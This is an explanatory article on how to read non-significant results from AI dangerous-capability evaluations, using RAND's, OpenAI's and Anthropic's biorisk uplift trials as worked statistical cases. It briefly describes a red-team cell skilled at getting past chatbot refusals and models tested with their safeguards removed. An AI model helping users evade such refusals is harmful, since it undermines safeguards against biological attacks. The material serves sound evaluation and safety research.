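# Reading a non-significant result from a dangerous-capability evaluation: does a large p-value support absence?

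## P-values, null hypotheses and tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a critical computer system or producing a pathogen. AI developers and governments use the results to decide what precautions a model needs. Some tests find no clear sign of the ability, either because people with the model's help did about as well as people without it or because the model failed its tasks. Evaluators may then report "no significant effect". That phrase has a narrow meaning in statistics, but readers easily take it for the much stronger claim that the ability is missing.

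### The uplift trial and the task suite

Non-significant results come from two designs, uplift trials and task suites. In an uplift trial, the organisers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task, and count the successes in each group. The uplift is the difference between the two success rates. In a task suite, evaluators run the model on each task in a list one or more times and mark every attempt as a pass or a fail. They use the number of successes, such as none in ten attempts, to estimate the success rate p, the model's true chance of success per attempt.

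SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift trials above automated tests as evidence, because the trials measure what people actually achieve in a laboratory. A trial with enough participants costs millions of dollars, while an automated test costs tens to hundreds of thousands to build, and evaluators can rerun it on each new model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, considers only one uplift trial in biology so far to be large enough. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task.

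### An invented trial with 40 people

Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a difficult laboratory procedure, with 20 randomly assigned to use a model and 20 to work without it. Seven of the 20 with the model succeed (35%), compared with four of the 20 without it (20%). The model appears to help, but chance may have put more of the skilled volunteers in the group that used it.

A null hypothesis is the statement whose fit with the data a p-value measures. Here it is "no uplift". If it is true, the same 11 people would have succeeded whichever group they landed in, and only the draw put seven of them in the group with the model. A short calculation gives the share of all possible draws that would put seven or more of the 11 there: 24%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions are true. (A two-sided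 test, which also counts draws equally lopsided in the other direction, gives 48%.)

The evaluators set a significance level before the trial, by convention 0.05. If the p-value is below that level, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant. Their p-value is 0.24, so they cannot reject the null hypothesis, and the result is "not significant".

The evaluators can go wrong in two ways. A false positive, or type I error, is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which here means announcing uplift where there is none. When the null hypothesis is true, the significance level limits these errors to 5% of trials in the long run. A false negative, or type II error, is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. The significance level doesn't limit how often this happens, which depends on how large the real effect is and how many people take part. A test's power is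 the chance that it gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. If the model really doubles the success rate, from 20% to 40%, a trial with 20 people in each group has a power of about 29%, so the evaluators would miss the doubling about seven times in ten. SecureBio argues that for biological risk, a false negative is much worse than a false positive.

If the trial had the same percentages but 200 people in each group, with 40 successes without the model and 70 with it, the p-value would drop below 0.001, even though the model is the same. A p-value above 0.05 can therefore come from a true null hypothesis or from a sample too small to show a real effect, and you can't tell which from the p-value alone. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, gives the same warning about claims that two methods perform equally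 well.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value. The 95% interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test. For the 40-person trial, it runs from about −12 to +42 percentage points by the usual approximation, a range that includes both no effect and a tripling of the success rate. For the 400-person trial, it runs from about 6 to 24 points. If evaluators repeated the trial endlessly, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often misread this as a 95% probability that the true effect lies in a particular interval.

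A p-value of 0.24 is calculated by assuming that the model gives no uplift, so it cannot be read as a 24% chance that this assumption is true. If evaluators ran the 40-person trial on 1,000 models, half of which double the success rate while the other half do nothing, about 355 of the helpful models and 489 of the useless ones would give non-significant results. This means that 42% of the non-significant results would come from models that do help. If only 100 of the 1,000 models were helpful, the share would be about 7%. The share changes even though the test is the same, because it depends on how common helpful models were to begin with, and a p-value contains no information about that.

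### Absence of evidence

The standard warning on this subject is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a one-page note by the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995). They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it shows no significant difference, since usually the researchers have only failed to find evidence of one. They described a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had put the number needed at 1,800. With so few patients, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference that mattered to doctors was real. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

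Altman and Bland's other example is a set of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, of which only five gave a significant result. Together, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but the non-significant results had long delayed recognition of the value of the main drug, streptokinase. Altman and Bland also doubted that a lack of clear evidence justifies inaction on suspected hazards such as pesticide residues in water. A test for a dangerous capability is more like the hazard case than a drug trial, because the effect being tested for is the harm.

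Statisticians have repeated the point many times since. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement that a large p-value does not show that an effect is absent. It also quotes "The money was spent" as the statistician Frank Harrell's "most brutally honest" summary of an underpowered study.

Researchers still make this mistake. The largest recent count is by Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*. They coded how 599 articles from ten psychology journals, published in 2009, 2015 or 2021, interpreted a non-significant result in their discussion sections. They estimate that 81% of such articles treated the result as showing no effect (95% interval 76% to 85%). Only about 5% explicitly raised the possibility that a real effect had gone undetected.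 The team found no significant change over the years, but noted that this may reflect a lack of power.

The 81% is probably an overestimate. Coders agreed only 79% of the time on whether a statement was a misreading, and they counted soft phrases such as "the groups were similar". When an article contained several statements, they picked the most revealing one, which was often incorrect. Counting only articles that claimed absence in the wider population, not just in the sample, gives 58%. Three earlier surveys of psychology articles used narrower criteria and found misreadings in 38%, 63% and 72%. The last survey covered only abstracts, and according to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), just 18% of its 137 negative statements correctly reported mere non-significance.

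Other fields do not look much better. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined 283 articles on animal behaviour and cognition. Of the 44 titles that mentioned a non-significant result, 84% presented it as no effect, as did 64% of the abstracts that reported one. They acknowledge that some authors may write "no difference" as shorthand for "no significant difference", which would be loose wording rather than bad inference.

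That excuse is harder to make for clinical trials, where doctors act on the conclusion. For *A review of high impact journals*, Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) read the abstracts of 50 trials with non-significant main results, published in four leading medical journals between 2017 and 2020. In 28 abstracts the researchers concluded that the treatments did not differ, in another 19 they stressed the lack of significance, and in one they acknowledged uncertainty. In one example, a trial of a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries, the researchers concluded that the procedure did not increase patients' exercise time more than a placebo did. Yet their confidence interval ran from −8.9 to 42 seconds, which included the 30-second gain they had designed the trial to detect. None of these surveys covers AI evaluations.

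### When a failed search does count

Altman and Bland's rule has a limit, because finding nothing is evidence of absence when the search would very probably have found the thing if it were there. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 1% would do so about 90% of the time. The model's ten failures are therefore fair evidence against the higher rate and almost none against the lower one. SecureBio accepts the principle for task suites, provided the evaluators have made a proper effort to draw out the model's full ability.

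Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, examined 169 non-significant results from medical trials published in 2021. For each, they calculated a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data: no effect, and the effect the trial was planned to detect. The data favoured "no effect" in 91% of cases, and by more than 100 to 1 in 52%, so calling the result "inconclusive" would have understated the evidence in about half of them. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron point out that these figures can overstate the case for no effect, because researchers sometimes justify a small sample by planning for an unrealistically large effect, which is likely to predict the data poorly. In the same set, however, Efthimiou and colleagues found 26 results with a better than 90% probability that the treatment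 was more effective than the control.

Non-significant results vary in how strongly they support "no effect", and in these data the size of the p-value hardly predicted that strength. The correlation between p-values and likelihood ratios was 0.16. The likelihood ratio favoured "no effect" by more than 100 to 1 in 45% of results with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.25, and in 50% of those with a p-value above 0.75. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in fertility trials using Bayes factors, which are similar to likelihood ratios but average over a range of possible effects. One trial with a p-value of 0.94 favoured the null hypothesis by less than 3 to 1, which the paper classes as inconclusive, while another with a p-value of 0.5 favoured it by about 9 to 1.

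A p-value depends on how far the estimate lies from zero relative to its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation. It can therefore be large even when the standard error is too large to rule out an effect that matters. If the estimate is exactly zero, the two-sided p-value is 1, the highest possible, whatever the standard error. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's formula then gives a likelihood ratio of e^(A²/2) for no effect versus the planned effect, where A is the planned effect divided by the standard error. The ratio is 1.6 in a small trial with A = 1 (power of about 17%) and nearly 3,000 with A = 4 (power of about 98%).

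Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, gives an example from finance in which effects start to matter at 0.1. One study has a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04, which excludes every effect that matters. Tan calls this a bounded null. The other has an interval from −0.45 to 0.48, which excludes almost no effects that matter, and Tan calls this a vacuous null. Tan puts both p-values at about 0.5, but the second interval's centre is so close to zero for its width that its p-value should be about 0.95, so the less informative study has the larger p-value.

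If the null hypothesis for a task suite is that the model's success rate is at most some threshold, and the model never succeeds, the p-value is 1 whether the evaluators ran three attempts or three thousand, because every possible result has at least zero successes.

Even so, some statisticians defend reading large p-values as support for the null hypothesis. On the confidence-distribution account, which starts from a distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity, a p-value of 0.8 means more support than one of 0.5. If they are right, evaluators could get a measure of absence from a number they already compute. Can a large p-value measure support for the null hypothesis, and would that support be a reason to believe that a dangerous ability is absent?

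## Stating a claim of absence as a hypothesis that the data can test

No statistic can measure support for the claim "the model lacks the ability", because it contains no number. Evaluators first have to choose a quantity, such as the uplift or the success rate, and decide how high it could go before the ability counts as dangerous. Then they have to decide which side of that threshold to treat as the null hypothesis. This choice determines which mistake the test guards against.

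### Four null hypotheses

The usual null hypothesis in an uplift trial is "no uplift", and its p-value in the invented 40-person trial was 0.24. A p-value this large means that the data would be unsurprising if the model gave no help, but they might be just as unsurprising if it helped a lot.

Evaluators who don't mind a trivial amount of help can instead test the hypothesis "uplift is at most the margin", where the margin is the smallest uplift that would matter. Suppose they set it at 20 percentage points, which in that trial would mean doubling the success rate. The observed uplift of 15 points is below the margin, and the usual approximation gives a p-value of about 0.64, so they can't reject that hypothesis. But they also can't reject the opposite hypothesis, "uplift is at least 20 points", which has a p-value of about 0.36 on the same data.

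For a task suite, the corresponding null is "the success rate p is at most p0", where p0 is the rate at which the ability would count as dangerous. A large p-value means that a model exactly at that threshold would often succeed at least as many times as the tested model did. If the tested model never succeeds, the p-value is always 1.

The reversed null hypothesis is that the danger is present, meaning that the success rate is at least p0 or the uplift is at least the margin. The data have to reject this hypothesis before anyone claims absence. If the model fails all n attempts, the p-value is (1 − p0)^n, the chance that a model with a success rate of exactly p0 would fail every time. With p0 at 20%, ten failures in ten attempts give a p-value of 0.11, which is too high to reject the reversed null, but fourteen in fourteen give 0.04, which is low enough.

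| Null hypothesis | What a small p-value means | What a large p-value means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | The model helps | The data fit no uplift, but may also fit a large one | 40-person trial: 0.24 |
| Uplift is at most the margin | The model helps by more than the margin | The data fit a tolerable uplift, but may also fit a dangerous one | 40-person trial, 20-point margin: 0.64 |
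| Success rate is at most p0 | The ability exceeds the danger level | The data fit a tolerable rate, but may also fit a dangerous one | Ten failures, any p0: 1 |
| Reversed null: success rate is at least p0, or uplift is at least the margin | The data rule out the danger level | The danger level remains possible | Ten failures, p0 of 20%: 0.11 |

The worst mistake in this setting is to declare a danger absent when it is present. Under the reversed null, that mistake is a false positive, so a significance level of 0.05 limits it to 5% of the tests in which the danger is real. If the null is "no uplift", the same mistake is a false negative, which the significance level does not limit.

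A trial can be planned so that a non-significant result also rejects uplift at the margin. This works if the trial has 95% power to detect uplift of that size, so that it misses such uplift only 5% of the time, and if the results vary about as much as the planners expected. Medical statisticians use the same reversal in equivalence tests, which check that two treatments differ by less than a set amount.

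### Choosing p0 and the margin

Even a 1% success rate per attempt can be dangerous, because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 1%, that is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A break-in that software can attempt every few minutes therefore needs a much lower p0 than an expensive laboratory procedure that takes weeks each time. N should include attempts by everyone who might try.

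Evaluators can derive the threshold from the total risk they would accept. To keep the chance of any success in N attempts by attackers below r, they would set p0 = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/N). With r at 5%, p0 is about 0.5% for ten attempts and 0.017% for 300. Rejecting the reversed null at those thresholds takes roughly 580 and 17,500 attempts without a single success, or about 58 times as many as the attackers would make. These figures assume that attempts are independent. If a model keeps failing for the same reason, an attacker gains less from repeated attempts, and evaluators also learn less from each extra failure.

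The margin for an uplift trial needs the same kind of reasoning, and evaluators also have to say whether it is a difference or a ratio. Doubling a 20% success rate adds 20 percentage points, while doubling a 0.1% rate adds 0.1 points. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, criticised the AI developer Anthropic for not explaining its thresholds. In one trial, Anthropic took a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk, but people with only the internet scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, so no model could reach the threshold unless scores can go above 100%.

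Evaluators should also fix the margin before they see the data. Otherwise they can always choose one large enough to rule out. For example, the 40-person trial's 95% interval ended at 42 points, so evaluators could use it to "rule out" an uplift of 45.

### RAND's red-team study

In January 2024, two organisations published trials of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect, and many readers found both results reassuring.

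The think tank RAND ran the smaller study. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organised researchers into 12 teams of three, called red cells, to play attackers. Each of the four scenarios had one team with only the internet and two that also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person to write a plan. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into a viability score.

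The null hypothesis was that the average viability score is the same with and without a chatbot. Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower (p = 0.64). The researchers also tested each chatbot and each kind of feasibility separately. They mentioned no correction for multiple comparisons, but a correction could only have raised p-values that were already too large to be significant.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023. They also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that the study could detect only differences of about one point. The first, larger claim was the one that spread. In its newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND wrote that the results suggest today's models "do not increase the operational risk". The news site DailyAI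 covered the study under the subheading "We're OK for now". Both added that future models might be more dangerous, but the data called for a caveat about the models RAND had already tested, because a study with only 12 teams left plenty of uncertainty about them.

The published scores can be used to test the reversed null. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on viability runs from about −1.25 to +0.80 points. The data reject an uplift of one point or more (one-sided p-value of about 0.01), but not one of half a point or more (about 0.07). The study therefore supports the claim that access to these two chatbots did not raise the average score by a full point, which is narrower than the newsletter's claim of absence. Even this claim needs some care because the researchers had not named one point as the margin that matters, and it covers only the combined score. On operational feasibility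 alone, teams with one of the chatbots scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.14), and the confidence interval extends to about +2.3.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND might have overstated its result because the trial covered only planning. Another problem is that the chatbots had their normal safeguards, and one refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the same model could do without safeguards.

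Walsh also pointed to an extra team that RAND added partway through, whose members were skilled at getting round such refusals. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 in the study, against an average of 2.81 for the chatbot-assisted red cells in the same scenario. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's careful reading of scientific papers, not to the chatbot. They also noted that only four experts had scored the plan, and that it had skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The case is weak evidence of uplift, but it shows how much the results depended on who was in each team. With four teams in the control group, one unusually good or bad team could change the average a lot.

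### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with a less reassuring result. In it, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students each worked alone for up to five hours. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone was given five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and all but two people finished in time. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers.

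With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students on a 10-point scale. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI tested the null hypothesis of "no uplift" separately for each measure, task and group of participants.

Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests. If no effect exists, two or three of 50 tests at the 0.05 level can be expected to come out significant by chance. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50, a p-value had to be below 0.001 to be significant. No difference met the corrected threshold. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

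OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", and that the uplift was too small to be conclusive. It also wrote that the special version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. News coverage mostly repeated the first statement. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a newsletter item, described the model as "no more risky than online search". Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* was closer to the study, and quoted Gizmodo's suspicion that OpenAI, under pressure from policymakers, wanted to ease the public's concerns.

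The sharpest criticism came from Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, who argued that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction. The correction is meant to stop researchers from trying many comparisons and announcing whichever one happens to work, but OpenAI had one obvious question in advance, which was whether the model makes people more accurate. The objection is strong because a correction makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common, and here a false negative is a missed danger. If OpenAI had used the reversed null, a stricter significance level would have made it harder to declare the model safe. Claiming that uplift is below the margin on every task would have needed no correction, because OpenAI would have had to reject the reversed null on every task.

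Marcus's other arguments are more mixed. He noted that more experts reached a score of 8 with the model than without it on all five tasks, and that five coins all land heads only once in 32 throws. But the same 50 people worked on all five tasks, so the results are not independent, as coin tosses are. If the model group happened to include stronger biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. He also pointed to the formulation task, on which four of 25 experts with the model reached that score, compared with one of 25 without it. Random assignment alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in the model group's favor about 17% of the time. Yet the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to +28 percentage points, so the result is not reassuring either.

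Marcus argued that you can't prove a null hypothesis. That is right about "no uplift", since no finite trial can show that an effect is exactly zero. But evaluators only need to reject an uplift large enough to matter, which they can do with a big enough trial.

OpenAI acknowledged in the study that the trial could detect only very large effects, that nobody yet knew how much uplift would be dangerous, and that false negatives may be far more harmful than false positives in this field. These are good reasons not to write "at most". The phrase sets an upper limit on the uplift, and a failure to reject "no uplift" doesn't provide one. OpenAI would have needed to choose a margin and show that the data exclude anything above it. With a margin of one point and the experts' result of 0.88, the standard error would have had to be below about 0.07 points, which is not realistic with 25 people in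 each group.

### Trials of later models

Anthropic has since run several trials of its own. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Anthropic's model Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did well, even without Claude, which left little room for the model to help. Anthropic concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way, which is the right reading of a null result from eight people.

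Anthropic's trials of written plans had a different result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, an online primer, reports average scores of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it, each plus or minus 13%. This 2.53-fold uplift was just under the 2.8-fold limit that Anthropic had set for acceptable risk.

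The data could not support a claim that the model stayed below the limit, because with groups this small an uplift of 2.8 times or more remains plausible. The one-sided p-value for that claim is about 0.3 or higher, whether the "plus or minus" is a standard deviation or the margin of a 95% interval. Instead of making the claim, Anthropic turned on a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Ho and Berg quote the company as having decided that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". This is the logic of the reversed null, in which the model counts as dangerous until the evidence rules that out.

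In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with PhD-level biologists in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Group | Participants | Average critical failures |
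|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six other biologists who had only the internet. The text of the card gives neither the statistical test nor the control group's average, so readers can't use it to judge the size of the uplift. The two Opus averages also show how rough such comparisons are. The newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, which could be due to chance in groups of ten or to a deadline of three days instead of four.

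Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the average fell below 1.8 critical failures. The best protocol from the Mythos Preview group had two, so all 12 participants were above that threshold. If at least half of all such biologists could get below it with the model's help, the chance that all 12 would fail to do so would be at most 1 in 4,096. So the trial, which rejects "no uplift", also gives strong evidence that typical users did not reach the danger level Anthropic had chosen.

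That danger level describes a typical user, but an attack may need only one person who gets everything right. None of the 12 people wrote a complete protocol, which rules out only success rates above about 22%. In a separate trial with no control group, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Zero out of ten rules out only rates above about 26%. The system card therefore contains fairly strong evidence of absence for the typical user, but very weak evidence of absence for the rare user who gets everything right.

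Later in 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 still fell short of Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Evidence from practical laboratory work has remained weaker, and includes the research group Active Site's non-significant trial with 153 participants.

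The later trials don't show that the reassuring headlines of 2024 were false, because Anthropic tested newer models, removed their safeguards and set different tasks. GPT-4 and RAND's chatbots may have given attackers very little help. The problem is that the data behind the headlines could not exclude a worrying amount of help, and that would still be true if every later model had turned out to be useless to attackers.

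Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, come closest to challenging the 2024 conclusions directly. They report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and they warn that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. But their evidence consists of conversations with the models, with no control group of people working without them. The models were also newer than those RAND tested in 2023. A larger trial of those older models, with a margin chosen in advance, would be needed to settle whether they gave dangerous uplift.

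## How a confidence distribution turns a p-value into support for the null

In the 40-person trial, "uplift is at most 20 points" had a p-value of 0.64 and "uplift is at least 20 points" had one of 0.36. The two add up to 1. Supporters of the confidence-distribution account use the data to compute a distribution over the possible values of the uplift, and they read a one-sided p-value as the share of that distribution that lies inside the hypothesis. On this reading, a large p-value counts as support for the hypothesis, not only as a failure to reject it.

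### Building the distribution

Suppose graders score attack plans on a ten-point scale. People with the model's help score 0.3 points higher on average than people without it, and the standard error of this difference is 0.4. For simplicity, assume that the estimate follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true uplift and that the standard error is exactly 0.4.

A confidence distribution (CD) is a function H that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible value θ of the true uplift. Cui and Xie (2021), in *Confidence Distribution and Distribution Estimation for Modern Statistical Inference*, give two conditions for H. For any given data set, H(θ) must rise from 0 to 1 as θ increases, as a cumulative distribution function does. If evaluators repeated the trial many times and calculated H at the true uplift each time, the results would have to be spread evenly between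 0 and 1.

For a normal estimate x with standard error s, the function is

H(θ) = Φ((θ − x)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. H rises from 0 to 1 because Φ does. It also meets the second condition. At the true value of θ, the quantity (θ − x)/s varies from trial to trial exactly like a standard normal variable, and Φ turns a standard normal variable into an evenly spread one. In the example, H is a normal distribution with its centre at 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

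Because H at the true uplift is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it lies between 0.025 and 0.975 in 95% of repeated trials. The values of θ for which H lies in that range therefore form a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from −0.48 to 1.08. The same curve gives a 90% interval from −0.36 to 0.96 and a 50% interval from 0.03 to 0.57.

Evaluators can also read one-sided p-values off the curve. Its height at 0 is H(0) = Φ(−0.75) = 0.23. The textbook calculation for "uplift is at most 0" assumes a true uplift of 0 and finds the chance of an estimate of 0.3 or more, which is 1 − Φ(0.75), also 0.23. The confidence distribution instead fixes the estimate at 0.3 and adds up the confidence assigned to uplifts below 0. The two results are equal because the normal curve is symmetric and keeps its shape wherever its centre lies.

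When evaluators estimate the standard error from small groups, they replace the normal curve with Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. With ten people in each group, the p-value for "at most 0" would still round to 0.23, but the one for "at least 1.3" would rise from 0.006 to 0.011. The correction therefore matters most for a reversed null hypothesis, where evaluators look for a small p-value.

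### From Fisher to strong and weak support

Under the usual frequency reading, H(0) = 0.23 describes how the method performs over many trials, rather than a 23% chance that the uplift is zero or negative. Reid's *Distributions for Parameters* compares a confidence level to a warranty on the procedure. Ronald Fisher, who proposed distributions of this kind in 1930, read them as probabilities. Reid illustrates his argument with a measurement that equals the true value plus an error. If we know how the errors vary, subtracting the error from the measurement seems to give a distribution for the true value. Fisher called this a fiducial distribution and thought it needed no prior. Reid quotes the statistician David Cox, who later called the proposal "almost certainly a major error".

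Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, suggested keeping the distribution without Fisher's claim. Cox noted that a single 95% interval does not express the sense in which the true value is likely to lie near the middle rather than near the ends, and proposed a "confidence distribution" built from the intervals at every level. Cox also separated inference, which concerns what we can conclude from the data, from decisions, which also depend on prior information and the consequences of being wrong. Mau (1987), in *On Cox's Confidence Distribution*, used the distribution to measure the evidence for "no material difference" between two populations, a problem close to the evaluators' own.

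*Combining Information from Independent Sources Through Confidence Distributions* (Singh, Xie and Strawderman, 2005) defines the two modern measures of support for a hypothesis. Strong support is the share of the CD that lies inside the hypothesis. Weak support is the highest value of 2 × min{H(θ), 1 − H(θ)} for any θ in the hypothesis. Strong support equals the usual p-value for a one-sided hypothesis such as "at most 0", and weak support equals the usual two-sided p-value for a single point such as "exactly 0".

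In *Confidence distribution (CD)*, Singh, Xie and Strawderman (2007) compare a CD to a compass needle because, at any wrong value of θ, it tends to put more of its weight on the side where the true value lies. They describe the CD as "an inferential output" and not as a distribution that the parameter follows, so no support value in the uplift example, even a high one, is the probability that θ lies in a given range.

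### A p-value defined by its performance

Liu, Liu and Xie (2020), in *p-Value as the Strength of Evidence Measured by Confidence Distribution*, complain that textbooks define the p-value by how to calculate it and leave large values without a meaning. They define it by how it behaves. Write Θ0 for the set of parameter values that a hypothesis allows. A number p, computed from the data and Θ0, is a p-value if it meets two conditions for every α between 0 and 1:

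- If the hypothesis is true, the chance that p ≤ α is at most α.
- If the hypothesis is false, the chance that p ≤ α approaches 1 as the sample grows.

The first condition limits false positives, and the second ensures that a false hypothesis is rejected once the sample is large enough. If the first holds only in the limit of large samples, the number is called a limiting p-value. The standard textbook p-values satisfy the definition.

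Many other numbers also meet both conditions, including some that carry no information about support. For example, if we take any valid p-value and change every result above 0.5 to 1, the new number still meets both conditions but no longer separates 0.8 from 0.6. The definition alone therefore can't establish that 0.8 is more support than 0.5. That claim has to rest on the particular p-value that Liu and colleagues construct from a confidence distribution.

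### Direct, indirect and full support

Their first ingredient is direct support, which is the same quantity as strong support:

direct support of Θ0 = ∫ dH(θ), with the integral running over Θ0.

The support for "uplift is at most 0" is all the confidence to the left of 0, H(0) = 0.23, which is the one-sided p-value. The support for "uplift is between −0.5 and 0.5" is H(0.5) − H(−0.5) = 0.69 − 0.02 = 0.67.

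Direct support for "uplift is exactly 0" is always zero, because a continuous distribution gives no weight to a single point. Very narrow intervals have nearly the same problem. Suppose researchers take 30 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and test whether the true mean lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Direct support can't exceed 0.044 even if the sample mean is exactly 0, so a test at the 0.05 level would always reject the hypothesis, including when it is true. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the test still rejected this interval too often with 5,000 measurements.

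They deal with this by adding indirect support, which they explain with the proverb "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The enemies of "exactly 0" are the values above it, which hold 0.77 of the CD, and the values below it, which hold 0.23. The stronger enemy leaves 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 for the hypothesis, and doubling this to allow for both directions gives 0.45. As a formula,

indirect support of a point θ = 2 × min{H(θ), 1 − H(θ)}.

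This is the ordinary two-sided p-value, which doubles the smaller tail. For an interval, Liu and colleagues use the lowest value the formula gives inside it, whereas weak support is the highest. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the lowest value is at −0.5, where H is 0.023, so the indirect support is just under 0.05.

Full support is the sum of the two, and Liu and colleagues propose it as the general p-value for any single interval, including a point or a one-sided range. A one-sided hypothesis such as "at most 0" extends without limit into the tail, where the indirect formula falls to zero, so only direct support remains and the result is 0.23. A point has only indirect support, which gives 0.45. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 has both, and its full support is 0.71. For a normal estimate x that lies above the midpoint of an interval from a to b, the sum simplifies to

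full support = Φ((a − x)/s) + Φ((b − x)/s),

which here is Φ(−2) + Φ(0.5) = 0.02 + 0.69.

When a hypothesis consists of separate ranges, Liu and colleagues use the largest full support among them as the p-value. For example, the reversed null of an equivalence test might be "uplift is −0.5 or lower, or 0.5 or higher". If its two ranges have full supports of 0.02 and 0.31, the p-value is 0.31 and the data do not reject it. In a real drug study with 24 volunteers, the same calculation gave a p-value of 0.0005 for the hypothesis that two formulations differ by at least a set amount. Liu and colleagues rejected that hypothesis and concluded that the formulations were equivalent, so they did not need to interpret a large p-value to claim absence.

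### The case for reading 0.8 as more support than 0.5

The usual description of a p-value as evidence against the null doesn't help a reader interpret a value of 0.8. Liu and colleagues think a p-value should instead be described as support for the null. If a one-sided p-value is the share of the CD inside the hypothesis, then more of the distribution lies there when the p-value is 0.8 than when it is 0.5. They limit the comparison to p-values from the same setting. In the uplift example, with the same standard error in both cases, an estimate of 0.5 would give a p-value of 0.5 for "uplift is at most 0.5", and an estimate of 0.16 would give 0.8. The lower estimate is clearly better evidence that the uplift is small.

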